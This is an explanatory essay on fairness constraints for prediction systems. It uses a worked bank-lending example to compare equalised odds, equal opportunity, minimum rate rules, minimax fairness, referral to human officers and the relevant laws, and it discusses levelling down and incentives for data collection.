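Hardt and colleagues offer a justification that applies even when nothing is scarce. A lender that is free to maximise profit may decide that predicting well for a small group is not worth the effort, and creditworthy members of that group may then be refused loans because the lender cannot identify them. Under equalised odds, poor predictions for that group lower the quality of the lender's decisions about everybody. This shifts the burden of uncertainty from the group to the lender, which can reduce the uncertainty by collecting better data.

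Under equalised odds, raising accuracy in group B from 70 to 80 per cent adds 100 correct decisions at the bank, because group A's predictions improve too. Without the constraint, it adds only 20.

The difference is larger when the group is smaller. If B had 20 of the 1,000 applicants, the same improvement would add 2 correct decisions without the constraint and still 100 with it. This is why Hardt and colleagues say that equalised odds gives a much stronger incentive than equal opportunity.

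Suppose a correct decision is worth $100 to the bank and the better data on B would cost $5,000. The gain from the data is worth $10,000 under equalised odds and $2,000 without it, so the bank would buy the data only if the constraint applied. The constraint creates the intended incentive, but group A still loses. It gets 640 correct decisions instead of the 720 it would get without the constraint, while B gets 160 instead of 140. Group A returns to 720 only if the bank learns to predict B as well as it can predict A.

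### What the incentive depends on

The argument assumes that the bank can improve its predictions for B. If B's errors come from noise, more records of the same kind will not help, and the bank may not be able to find anything new to measure. In that case the 160 extra mistakes in A are permanent and pointless. Hardt and colleagues advise using post-processing only when better features and more data are "no longer an option", but that is when the incentive cannot lead to better predictions.

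It also assumes that the decision maker bears the harm of the mistakes. At the bank this is only half true. Of the 160 extra mistakes in A, 80 are loans to people who will default, which cost the bank money. The other 80 are refusals of people who would have repaid, and those people bear much of the harm but cannot improve the bank's data. In the cancer example, patients bear nearly all the harm of a missed tumour, and a company that sells the system may bear none unless hospitals or courts make it pay.

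Finally, the bank has to stay in business, and the improvement has to be worth its price. Counting correct decisions doesn't show whether either condition is met. Suppose again that the bank earns $18 on a repaid loan and loses $82 on a default.

| Accuracy in B | Profit without the constraint | Profit under equalised odds |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | $3,200 | $0 |
| 80% | $3,200 | $0 |
| 85% | $3,500 | $1,500 |
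| 90% | $4,000 | $4,000 |

When predictions for B are 70 or 80 per cent accurate, the bank's best choice under equalised odds is to lend to nobody, so the improvement to 80 per cent, which added 100 correct decisions, earns it nothing. The bank starts to profit only above 82 per cent, and needs about 88 per cent to get back to $3,200. If better data on B would cost more than the bank could then earn, it would do better to close the lending programme, and nobody in either group would get a loan.

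In the credit-score study, equalised odds cost the lender about a fifth of its maximum profit. A lender in that position might accept the loss, and keep making worse decisions than its predictions allow, if better data cost more than the profit it would recover.

### What economic models predict

Several theoretical papers support the incentive argument. *Social Bias Meets Data Bias* (2022) studies a firm whose data on one group are biased. Without a fairness constraint, the biased data do not affect the firm's decisions about the other group, so it has little reason to correct the data if the first group is small. A constraint links the two groups' decision rules, so correcting the data improves the firm's decisions about both.

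In *The Effects of Competition and Regulation on Fairness in Data-Driven Markets*, Elzayn and Fish (2019) model a monopolist that buys training data separately for each group and attracts more customers when its errors are lower. It buys less data on smaller groups and on groups whose data cost more. A rule requiring equal errors lowers the minority's error and usually raises the majority's.

Suppose that data cost the same for both groups, that error falls with the square root of the amount of data, and that the majority is four times the size of the minority. A firm that chooses an error of 10 per cent for the majority will then choose 15.9 per cent for the minority. If a rule requires the two errors to be exactly equal, the firm will choose 11.7 per cent for both, buying 84 per cent more data on the minority and 27 per cent less on the majority.

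The constraint changes what data the firm collects here, as Hardt and colleagues expected, but the firm also makes its predictions worse for the majority. A rule that only capped every group's error at 11.7 per cent would help the minority just as much and leave the majority at 10 per cent. (The next section discusses minimum standards like this.) Elzayn and Fish warn that their assumptions do not fit lending, insurance or facial recognition, where accuracy does not always benefit both firms and the people they judge.

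Fu, Aseri and colleagues, in *“Un”Fair Machine Learning Algorithms*, reach the opposite conclusion about investment. In their model, a firm decides how much effort to put into separating good applicants from bad ones. The same effort improves predictions for both groups, but faster for the "regular" group than for the "protected" one. They prove that the firm never puts in more effort under equal opportunity than under a single threshold for everybody, and generally puts in less.

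Extra effort lets the firm lower its thresholds and accept more good applicants. With a single threshold, it lowers the threshold equally for both groups. Under equal opportunity, it has to lower the protected group's threshold faster, so it accepts more bad applicants from that group, which reduces the return on effort.

Suppose that, at the firm's current effort, good applicants in the regular group have scores spread evenly from 0.4 to 1, and bad ones from 0 to 0.6. In the protected group, good applicants' scores are spread evenly from 0.2 to 1, and bad ones' from 0 to 0.8. The firm uses a threshold of 0.6 for both groups.

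| | Good regular applicants approved | Good protected applicants approved | Bad protected applicants approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single threshold | 67% | 50% | 25% |
| Equal opportunity, same effort | 67% | 67% | 42% |
| Equal opportunity, a quarter less effort | 43% | 43% | 25% |

If the firm's effort stays the same, equal opportunity helps the protected group. If the firm cuts its effort by a quarter, good applicants in both groups have a worse chance than under the single threshold. How far a firm would cut back depends on its costs, but Fu and colleagues prove that both groups can lose when lending to the protected group is risky enough.

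Their proof does not cover equalised odds directly, but the bank example suggests when each side is right. Under equalised odds, the number of correct decisions is 1,000 times B's accuracy, so the bank gains nothing from improving its predictions for A alone.

| Investment | Accuracy in A | Accuracy in B | Extra correct decisions, no constraint | Extra correct decisions, equalised odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
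| More data on B | stays at 90% | 70% to 80% | 20 | 100 |
| Improvement for both groups equally | 90% to 95% | 70% to 75% | 50 | 50 |
| Improvement mainly for A | 90% to 95% | 70% to 72% | 44 | 20 |

By this measure, equalised odds makes an investment more attractive if it improves accuracy by more percentage points for B than for A, and less attractive if it does the reverse. Hardt and colleagues have the first kind of investment in mind, and Fu and colleagues model something like the third. Under equalised odds, a firm that can buy records on one group at a time has good reason to do so, but one that can only buy a better general-purpose model may spend less.

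Other models bear on whether firms would withdraw. Chaintreau, Maio and Ziani (2025), in *The Cost of Balanced Training-Data Production in an Online Data Market*, consider a rule that requires a balanced mix of groups in training data, rather than equal error rates. In a small market, sellers may be unable to cover the cost of producing balanced data and may stop producing data, which harms the group the rule was meant to help. In a large and growing market, the cost can shrink to a negligible share of everybody's gains. *Implementing Fairness Constraints in Markets Using Taxes and Subsidies* (2022) gives an example in which buyers who must satisfy parity constraints leave the market and unconstrained buyers take all the goods.

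A firm may also respond by learning less about a group. *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness* (2024) criticises a fairness measure under which a developer could pass by under-representing a hard-to-predict group in the data. It finds that measures of equality encourage data collection when a model performs about equally well for every group, because better estimates help the developer to show this. If the model performs unequally, better estimates expose the gap. An auditor needs about 65 repayers from each group to detect the bank's gap in true positive rates, so a bank that followed up only 20 repayers in B might pass a test that ignores gaps too small to distinguish from chance.

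All these predictions come from mathematical models. There seems to be hardly any field evidence on whether fairness constraints change what data firms collect, partly because few firms have had to meet one. Fu and colleagues say that equal opportunity violates American employment law and so remains a proposal. They tested one of their assumptions, that models learn more easily about some groups than others, on 3,776 loan applications to the crowdfunding site Prosper. Their best model predicted repayment correctly for 73 per cent of men and 65 per cent of women, which supports the assumption but doesn't show how a lender would react to a constraint.

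### Equal concern

Another defence is that equalising error rates shows equal concern for everyone. Mittelstadt and colleagues cite Matthias Kuppler and others, who endorse strict equality of errors and see no obvious reason why some people should deserve a higher chance of a wrong prediction than others. If accuracy is something the institution provides, it seems natural to provide it equally by default.

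Mittelstadt and colleagues reply that this argument ignores the harm of lowering accuracy for the better-predicted group. Even if nobody deserves a higher chance of error than anyone else, that does not mean an institution should add errors until the chances match. If a hospital could find 80 of 100 tumours in one group but chooses to find only 70 to match the rate in another, it does not show more concern for the other group.

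Levelling down can also express different attitudes, depending on who does it and why. When a court ordered Jackson, Mississippi, to desegregate its public swimming pools, the city closed them all. This left Black and white residents equally without public pools, and the US Supreme Court upheld the closure in 1971. Few people would say the closure showed equal concern for Black residents, since the city chose to have no pools rather than let Black and white residents share them.

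Benton County in Oregon did something similar, but with the opposite meaning. After opponents went to court to stop it extending marriage licences to same-sex couples, the county suspended all marriage licences until the courts settled the matter. Many gay and lesbian residents saw this as support, because the county was pressing the state to include them and meant the suspension to be temporary.

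Mittelstadt and colleagues think levelling down in prediction could sometimes serve the same purpose. A developer could hold back the more accurate predictions for the advantaged group, which may be the company's largest market, until the system works acceptably for the others. This is close to Hardt and colleagues' incentive argument, except that somebody applies the pressure deliberately and plans to end it. Post-processing doesn't require such a plan, so a bank that reverses a quarter of its predictions for group A can go on doing so indefinitely without anybody improving its predictions for group B.

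### Sharing the burden of a flawed system

A related defence is about who should bear the burden of imperfect predictions. *Fairness in Ranking under Uncertainty* (2021) makes this case for a job portal that ranks candidates and knows less about an under-represented group. If the portal maximises its own benefit, that group bears almost all the burden of the uncertainty. Under the paper's fairness rule, which is not equalised odds, the portal and the candidates share the burden more evenly. Someone might similarly argue that if a system will make mistakes, one group should not suffer most of them.

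Making predictions worse for group A can share group B's burden when errors can move from one group to the other. If a bank has 400 loans to give, it can take some from A and give them to B, which lightens B's burden. When nothing is scarce, the extra mistakes in A don't help anyone. Members of A who want to share B's burden could do so better by helping to pay for better data on B.

Levelling down may also weaken the solidarity used to justify it. Mittelstadt and colleagues warn that it can provoke a backlash and stigmatise the group it is meant to help, since people in the better-off group lose something and can see that nobody gained.

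### Equality of opportunity

In *A Moral Framework for Understanding of Fair ML*, Heidari, Loi and colleagues give equalised odds a basis in political philosophy. They start from John Rawls's idea that people with the same talent and willingness to use it should have the same prospects, whatever their background. Economists have put this into mathematical form, requiring that among people who are alike in everything they can be held accountable for, the distribution of benefits does not depend on circumstances such as race or sex.

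To apply this to prediction, Heidari and colleagues compare what people get with what they deserve. In a loan decision, let 1 stand for getting a loan and 0 for being refused, and assume that repayers deserve 1 and defaulters 0. The advantage a person receives from the system is then

advantage = decision received − decision deserved

Someone who would repay but is refused a loan has an advantage of −1, someone who would default but gets a loan has +1, and everyone else has 0. Rawlsian equality of opportunity requires that equally deserving people have the same chance of each result in every group. Here that means repayers in every group have the same chance of being wrongly refused, and defaulters in every group have the same chance of being wrongly approved, which is what equalised odds requires.

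The proof depends on the assumption that everyone with the same outcome is equally deserving. Heidari and colleagues stress that this can easily be false, because outcomes may reflect past injustice. One borrower may default through recklessness and another because the only employer in town closed, yet equalised odds treats them alike. People are also sometimes accountable for the risk they create rather than for the outcome. The law punishes drunk drivers, for example, although most of them never cause an accident. Heidari and colleagues show that this view of accountability supports a different test, which requires predictions to be equally reliable in every group.

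Even if the assumption holds, equality of opportunity does not clearly require levelling down. Heidari and colleagues point out that some egalitarians would depart from equality whenever this makes the worst-off group better off, a rule known as max-min. They present it as an answer to the levelling-down objection, because a disadvantaged group may care more about how well it does than about how it compares with others. Reversing predictions in A does nothing for B by itself, so under max-min the bank would have a reason to do it only if worse decisions in A led somebody to improve the decisions in B. There is hardly any evidence for this part of Hardt and colleagues' argument.

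## What can be required instead of equalised odds?

Several other requirements would let the bank make more correct decisions than equalised odds would, and some would get more people in group B a loan. The table compares them. In each row, the bank chooses the most accurate rule that meets the requirement, counting both kinds of mistake equally. It may change its model's predictions by group, with a lottery where necessary.

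| Requirement | Repayers approved in A, of 400 | Defaulters approved in A, of 400 | Repayers approved in B, of 100 | Defaulters approved in B, of 100 | Correct, of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 360 | 40 | 70 | 30 | 860 |
| Equalised odds | 280 | 120 | 70 | 30 | 700 |
| Gaps of up to 0.05 | 300 | 100 | 70 | 30 | 740 |
| Equal opportunity | 360 | 40 | 90 | 77 | 833 |
| True positive rate of at least 0.8 in each group | 360 | 40 | 80 | 53 | 847 |
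| Lowest possible error in the worst-predicted group | 360 | 40 | 70 | 30 | 860 |

The last column does not show what happens in B. Only equal opportunity and the minimum rate give loans to more of B's repayers. Under both, the bank also lends to many more of B's defaulters, so the share of correct decisions in B falls from 70 per cent to 57 per cent under equal opportunity and 63 per cent under the minimum rate.

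### Allowing a gap

Suppose the bank may leave a gap of up to t in each rate. Group A's true positive rate can then be t above B's and its false positive rate t below. This puts A at (0.3 − t, 0.7 + t), where the bank decides correctly for a share 0.7 + t of the group. With B's 140 correct decisions, the total is

800 × (0.7 + t) + 140 = 700 + 800t

At t = 0.05 this is 740, and the bank reverses 150 of A's predictions instead of 200. At t = 0.1 it is 780, and at t = 0.2 the original model passes unchanged. No tolerance changes any decision in B, so loosening the tolerance only reduces the damage to A.

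Somebody has to choose t. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (Narla, 2026) follows researchers' common practice of accepting differences below 0.1 between groups' shares of "yes" predictions, and describes this as a convention with no legal force. For error rates, a gap of 0.1 can be large or small, depending on the rates themselves. At the bank, repayers in B would be refused one and a half times as often as those in A (30 in 100 against 20). If a detention tool had false positive rates of 0.01 and 0.11, harmless people in one group would be jailed eleven times as often as those in the other.

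### Equal opportunity

As before, the bank keeps its decisions for A and uses a lottery to approve two-thirds of the people in B it had refused. Twenty more creditworthy people get loans, but so do 47 more people who will default. Equal opportunity doesn't account for the harm to those who default, who can end up worse off than if the bank had refused them.

These rates would be much harder to accept in a court, where "yes" means detention. The court would jail 77 of every 100 harmless people in B and 10 of every 100 in A, and its system would still satisfy equal opportunity.

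Equal opportunity can also lead to levelling down. The bank leaves A's approvals unchanged only because A is large. Suppose each group had 500 applicants, half of whom would repay. Raising B's true positive rate to 0.9 would give 733 correct decisions, while lowering A's to 0.7 by cancelling two-ninths of its approvals would give 756. Software that looks for the most accurate solution would refuse 50 more repayers in A, and nobody in B would gain. In this example, the same happens whenever A makes up less than 60 per cent of the applicants.

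### Minimum rates

Mittelstadt and colleagues propose a minimum rate constraint, which requires every group to reach a stated level of some rate. Making predictions worse for the better-off group never helps to meet this constraint, so a method that maximises accuracy gains nothing by doing so.

If the bank must approve at least 80 per cent of repayers in each group, A already qualifies. In B the bank approves a third of the people it had refused, which adds 10 repayers and 23 defaulters. It now makes 80 + 47 = 127 correct decisions there, and 847 in total. Raising the minimum further loses about 1.3 correct decisions per percentage point until it reaches 90 per cent, where the result is the same as under equal opportunity. Above 90 per cent the bank has to approve more people in A as well, and loses about 33 correct decisions per point. A minimum of 95 per cent would leave only 667 correct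 decisions, fewer than under equalised odds.

Mittelstadt and colleagues meet such a minimum by adjusting the threshold separately for each group. They try many combinations of thresholds and record the accuracy and the lowest rate in any group for each combination. They discard every combination that another one beats on both measures, and the user chooses from the rest.

One experiment tested this on the census income data by comparing the shares of men and women predicted to have a high income. Requiring equal shares steadily lowered the advantaged group's share as the gap closed. Requiring a minimum share instead raised only the disadvantaged group's share until it matched the other group's, and then raised both together. Accuracy dropped sharply as the minimum approached 1, because more than three-quarters of the people in the data do not have a high income.

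They also tried a smaller step, raising women's share only to the level that the equality rule had reached. This left men's predictions and accuracy unchanged. Of the three solutions, only the equality rule made predictions less accurate for men. Raising women's share all the way to men's reduced accuracy more than the smaller step did.

Their other experiment used the true negative rate, which is 1 minus the false positive rate, and the result was similar. Requiring equality lowered the rate in the better-off group, though the curve was noisy. Requiring a minimum raised the rate in the worse-off group until the two groups' rates nearly matched. Mittelstadt and colleagues measured everything on the training data because results on new people were noisier, so the experiments show how the two kinds of rule behave but not how well they would work in practice.

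*OxonFair* (2024) describes a software toolkit that can, for example, require a true positive rate of at least 0.7 for every group in a set of skin images. It has an option to block levelling down, which works because a group's true positive rate can only rise as its share of "yes" predictions rises. Developers can also impose minimum rates during training. *Private Rate-Constrained Optimization with Applications to Fair Learning* (2025) writes equalised odds and a cap on false negative rates as constraints of the same general form, so one training method can handle either.

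The weakness of requiring a minimum rate for every group is that somebody must choose both the rate and the minimum. *What's Distributive Justice Got to Do with It?* (2024) notes that "levelling up" does not specify which rate has to clear the minimum, so it covers many different criteria. *Resource-constrained Fairness* (2024) asks why, if missed cancers are the harm, a hospital should not call everybody in for follow-up tests. A minimum true positive rate alone gives no reason to test fewer people.

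A minimum true positive rate could be combined with a cap on the false positive rate, but it may be impossible to meet both. The bank's predictions for group B allow a gap of at most 0.4 between the two rates, so no adjustment to those predictions can combine a true positive rate of 0.8 with a false positive rate below 0.4. Mittelstadt and colleagues concede that raising both kinds of correct prediction at once "may not be possible". The two limits would work better as a condition for using the model at all.

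A regulator setting the minimum also needs to know what the bank earns and loses on its loans. Suppose again that it earns $18 on a repaid loan and loses $82 on a default. With a minimum of 0.8, it would earn $3,200 in A and lose about $2,930 in B. With a minimum of 0.82, it would lose money overall and might stop lending altogether.

### Minimising the worst group's error

Minimax fairness requires the highest error rate of any group to be as low as possible. At the bank, the highest is group B's 30 per cent. Changing the predictions cannot reduce it, so the model stays as it is.

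Taken literally, though, the requirement also allows the equalised-odds solution, in which both groups have an error of 30 per cent. Martinez, Bertran and Sapiro (2020), in *Minimax Pareto Fairness*, therefore consider only models that are Pareto-efficient, meaning that no other available model is at least as good for every group and better for one. They call this avoiding unnecessary harm. Diana, Gill and colleagues (2020), in *Minimax Group Fairness*, instead set a cap on every group's error and choose the model with the lowest overall error among those that meet it. Under either condition, the bank makes 860 correct decisions.

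The method does more when a single model has to serve everybody without using their group, as the law often requires. Diana and colleagues describe training as a game between a "learner", which picks models, and a "regulator", which sets a weight for each group:

1. Start with each group's weight equal to its share of the population.
2. Train the model that has the lowest weighted error.
3. Multiply each group's weight by the exponential of its error under that model times a step size, so that badly predicted groups gain weight.
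4. Repeat the training and reweighting many times, then use a mixture that picks one of the trained models at random for each decision.

Suppose the bank can train two new models. One is wrong for 10 per cent of A and 30 per cent of B, and the other for 20 per cent of A and 15 per cent of B. With weights of 0.8 on A and 0.2 on B, their weighted errors are 0.14 and 0.19, so the learner picks the model that favours A. B's weight then grows relative to A's by a factor of about 1.22 a round (with a step size of 1), and after five rounds the learner switches to the model that favours B. A's error is now higher, so A's weight slowly recovers. The learner settles into using the model that favours A in one round out of five, and the resulting mixture is wrong for 18 per cent of each group.

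That gives 820 correct decisions. B has 24 more than before and A has 64 fewer, but here B could not gain without A losing. Diana and colleagues prove that the mixture's highest group error comes within ε of the lowest possible after ln(K)/(2ε²) rounds, where K is the number of groups. For two groups and ε = 0.05, this is about 139 rounds. The proof assumes that each round finds the model with the lowest weighted error, which is realistic for simple regression but not for most yes-or-no predictions.

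This algorithm never gives anyone a negative weight, unlike the exponentiated-gradient method for equalised odds. Martinez and colleagues use a similar loop that shifts weight towards the groups whose error is at or above the lowest worst-group error found so far, but they keep the best single model instead of a mixture.

Both teams compared minimax fairness with equal errors. On the COMPAS data, with race and sex groups protected at once, Diana and colleagues' minimax model had group errors ranging from 0.295 to about 0.325. A model trained to equalise the errors had an error of 0.38 to 0.39 in every group, so even the worst-predicted group did better under minimax. These figures come from the training data and measure overall error, not the separate false positive and false negative rates.

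Martinez and colleagues came closer to equalised odds when they predicted deaths in intensive care at a Boston hospital. They divided patients into eight groups by age, ethnicity and whether they died, so each group's accuracy was either a true positive rate or a true negative rate.

| Model | Overall accuracy | Accuracy in worst group | Largest gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 89.5% | 19.0% | 80.5 points |
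| Groups sampled equally | 79.4% | 66.8% | 22.6 points |
| Minimax | 76.2% | 72.6% | 17.1 points |
| Minimax, then post-processed to equalise accuracy | 72.4% | 72.0% | 11.4 points |

The minimax model greatly improved results for the worst group but lowered overall accuracy by 13 points. Sampling the groups equally, a much simpler step, achieved most of the improvement. Post-processing the minimax model narrowed the gap further, but it lowered overall accuracy by another 4 points and did not help the worst group.

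Minimax fairness has two main weaknesses. It can leave a large gap between groups, as it does at the bank, where repayers in B are still three times as likely as those in A to be refused. It can also favour a model that is much worse for one group and only slightly better for another. Without Diana and colleagues' cap, a model that was wrong for 29 per cent of A and 29.9 per cent of B would count as an improvement on the bank's, although it would make 152 more mistakes in A and only 0.2 fewer in B.

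The result also depends on how "worst" is measured. On the census data, where few women have high incomes, men are the worst-predicted group by accuracy. Martinez and colleagues' linear minimax model raised men's accuracy from 80.5 to 81.0 per cent and lowered women's from 92.3 to 91.9. These changes are no bigger than the random variation between runs, but they are in the wrong direction for anyone worried that models miss high-earning women.

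Diana and colleagues cap the highest false positive rate of any group and keep overall error as low as they can within that cap. They don't just minimise that rate, because a model that always predicts "no" would bring it to zero. On COMPAS, the most accurate model had a false positive rate of about 0.37 in the worst group. A cap of 0.05 gave an overall error of 0.39, and a cap of zero gave 0.44.

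*Minimax Group Fairness in Strategic Classification* (Diana, Sharifi-Malvajerdi and Vakilian, 2024) extends the idea by counting errors after people have changed their features to get a "yes". Its example is students with equal ability, only some of whom can afford a tutor for an admissions test. *Worst-Group Equalized Odds Regularization for Multi-Attribute Fair Medical Image Classification* (2026) combines the two criteria by penalising the worst subgroup's disparities in missed and false diagnoses during training.

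### Limits on how many people can get a "yes"

All of these requirements change when the number of loans is fixed. Singh, Kalita and Singh (2026), in *Operationalizing Fairness*, studied a system that must use one threshold for everybody, because US law often forbids separate ones, and can say "yes" to only a limited share of people. They choose the threshold that minimises

α × false negative rate + β × false positive rate + γ × gap in true positive rates

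where α, β and γ say how much each matters. If this threshold would select too many people, they raise it until the numbers fit. In more than 80 per cent of the settings they tried, on three data sets, the limit on numbers determined the threshold, so changing the weight on fairness had no effect. A bank with 400 loans and one threshold would lend to the 400 people in A whom it expects to repay and to nobody in B, whatever γ was.

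Equal opportunity and helping the worst-off group may require a lender to divide its loans between groups differently. *Fairness in Limited Resources Settings* (2026) shows that the two can coincide when base rates are equal, but that equal opportunity gives more to the group with the higher base rate when they differ. Suppose groups C and D have 100 applicants each, of whom 50 in C and 20 in D would repay, and the lender knows who will repay but has only 28 loans. Equal opportunity gives 20 loans to C and 8 to D, so that 40 per cent of the repayers in each group get one. A rule that maximises the number of successful loans in whichever group has fewer gives 14 to each.

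### Referring uncertain cases to a person

The bank can also let the model decide clear cases and pass the others to a loan officer. A common measure of uncertainty is the entropy of the prediction,

−p × log₂(p) − (1 − p) × log₂(1 − p)

where p is the predicted chance of repayment. It is 0 when the model is certain and 1 when p is one half. The bank refers everyone whose entropy is above a chosen cut-off.

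In group A, 90 per cent of the people the model approves repay and 10 per cent of those it refuses would have, so the entropy is 0.47 for both. In group B the figures are 70 and 30 per cent, and the entropy is 0.88. A cut-off of 0.8 therefore sends all 200 people in B to the loan officers and nobody from A. If the officers are right about 80 per cent of them, the bank makes 880 correct decisions. If they are right about 60 per cent, it makes 840. Referral helps B only if the officers are right more often than the model, which is right about 70 per cent of the group, and the bank has to check whether they are.

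*Who Should Predict?* (2023) builds this check into training. The developer trains the model and the referral rule together on past cases that include both a person's prediction and the true outcome, counting the person's mistakes as well as the model's. The developer can also cap the share of cases referred. If the bank's officers could see only 100 applicants from B and were right about 80 of them, the total would be 870.

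*Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (2020) reports that on five image and text data sets, letting a model abstain could raise average accuracy while widening the gaps between groups. This was especially likely when the model relied on misleading patterns, probably because it then made confident mistakes about the affected group and did not abstain on them. Abstention helped every group when the model had first been trained to be about equally accurate for all of them.

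Audits also need to check referral rates, because a system can have equal error rates among the people it decides about while referring most of one group elsewhere. *From Soft Classifiers to Hard Decisions* (2018) measures error rates only among the cases that the system decides, and suggests that a designer might also minimise the share of cases referred or equalise it across groups. *Classification with abstention but without disparities* (2021) gives a post-processing method that lets the designer set each group's referral rate while enforcing a fairness constraint.

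In *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025), Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues examine referral under British law, using consumer credit and predictions of reoffending as examples. Models tend to be less certain about under-represented groups, so referral would make members of those groups wait longer and depend more on the individual officer. They argue that this could be unlawful discrimination under the Equality Act 2010. They think it legally safer to show the officer every prediction and flag the uncertain ones, although that carries risks too.

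They are less sure that a flag improves decisions. People often follow a model's recommendation even when it is wrong, and a loan officer cannot predict any better than the model whether an applicant will repay. Their analysis is legal, and they did not test either design on real officers.

### Measuring the gap without closing it

The least demanding option is to require the bank to measure the gaps and investigate large ones, but not to change its model. The bank keeps its 860 correct decisions, and B's members gain only if the bank finds a cause it can fix. If better records raised its accuracy in B to 80 per cent, it would make 880 correct decisions and A would lose nothing. But a bank may find the gap and do nothing about it.

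Narla's results support measuring the gap between groups before trying to correct it. He applied Fairlearn's post-processing tool to eight evaluations, including criminal justice, lending, healthcare and education. Where the original gap in "yes" predictions between groups was above 0.2, post-processing narrowed it in 9 of 14 combinations of model and data. Where the gap was below 0.05, post-processing widened it in 3 of 4. All five failures in the high-gap cases reversed when Narla either excluded very small groups or chose the thresholds on separate data. The evidence is limited because only four cases were near-fair, and it bears only indirectly on equalised odds because he sorted the cases by demographic parity.

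Gaps can also return after an audit, when a firm retrains its model or its customers change. Narla's monitor adds up the amount by which each new measurement of the gap exceeds 0.11 and raises an alarm when the sum passes 0.1. If the monthly gap stays at 0.14, the sum grows by 0.03 a month and the alarm sounds in the fourth month. Narla tested the monitor only on simulated changes.

*Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs* (Tan, Hu and Zhang, 2026) compared fairness methods with carefully tuned ordinary models on seven image data sets. Most of the methods did not reliably beat the ordinary models once accuracy counted as well. The exception was data augmentation, which trains a model on altered copies of its images and often narrowed gaps between groups without lowering accuracy. The choice of training algorithm and its learning rate also affected fairness,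 so some earlier successes may have come from comparing a new method with a badly tuned model.

They judge a method by whether it raises any group's error above its level under the ordinary model. By this test equalised odds harms A at the bank, as expected. But equal opportunity and the minimum rate also fail, because they raise B's error to 43 and 37 per cent. The 20 people in B who get a loan they can repay would probably disagree that equal opportunity had harmed their group. Anyone who uses a test based on accuracy is assuming that refusing someone who would repay is as bad as approving someone who would default.

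### What laws and standards specify

Legislators have mostly left the choice of fairness measure to developers, standards bodies and courts. The EU's AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems to examine their data for bias. For the uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as some in hiring and credit, this duty applies from 2 December 2027. According to *Rethinking Fairness Metrics for Multi-Class and Multi-Group Assessment*, neither the Act nor the EU's data protection law specifies how to measure bias. EU discrimination law prohibits neutral-looking practices that put a group at a particular disadvantage without good justification. A firm may have to prove that it has not discriminated if there is a statistical gap between groups, but the law does not specify which gap counts.

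*How Supply Chain Dependencies Complicate Bias Measurement and Accountability Attribution* (2026), a paper on AI in hiring, finds the same vagueness in Colorado's law, which requires "reasonable care" without defining it. New York City's law is more specific and requires a measurement of demographic parity. The US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission's four-fifths rule also compares selection rates. It treats a group's rate as evidence of adverse impact if that rate is below 80 per cent of the most-favoured group's rate. Narla notes that the rule is a guideline for employment and that US credit law has not adopted it.

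None of these rules mentions equalised odds, and a firm that improves its error rates may do worse under them. Suppose an employer had the bank's numbers, with "yes" meaning a job offer. The original model selects half of each group, so it passes the four-fifths rule, although it rejects 30 per cent of the good candidates in B and 10 per cent of those in A. Under equal opportunity the employer would still select 50 per cent of A but 83 per cent of B. A's rate would be 60 per cent of B's, so the employer would fail the four-fifths rule.
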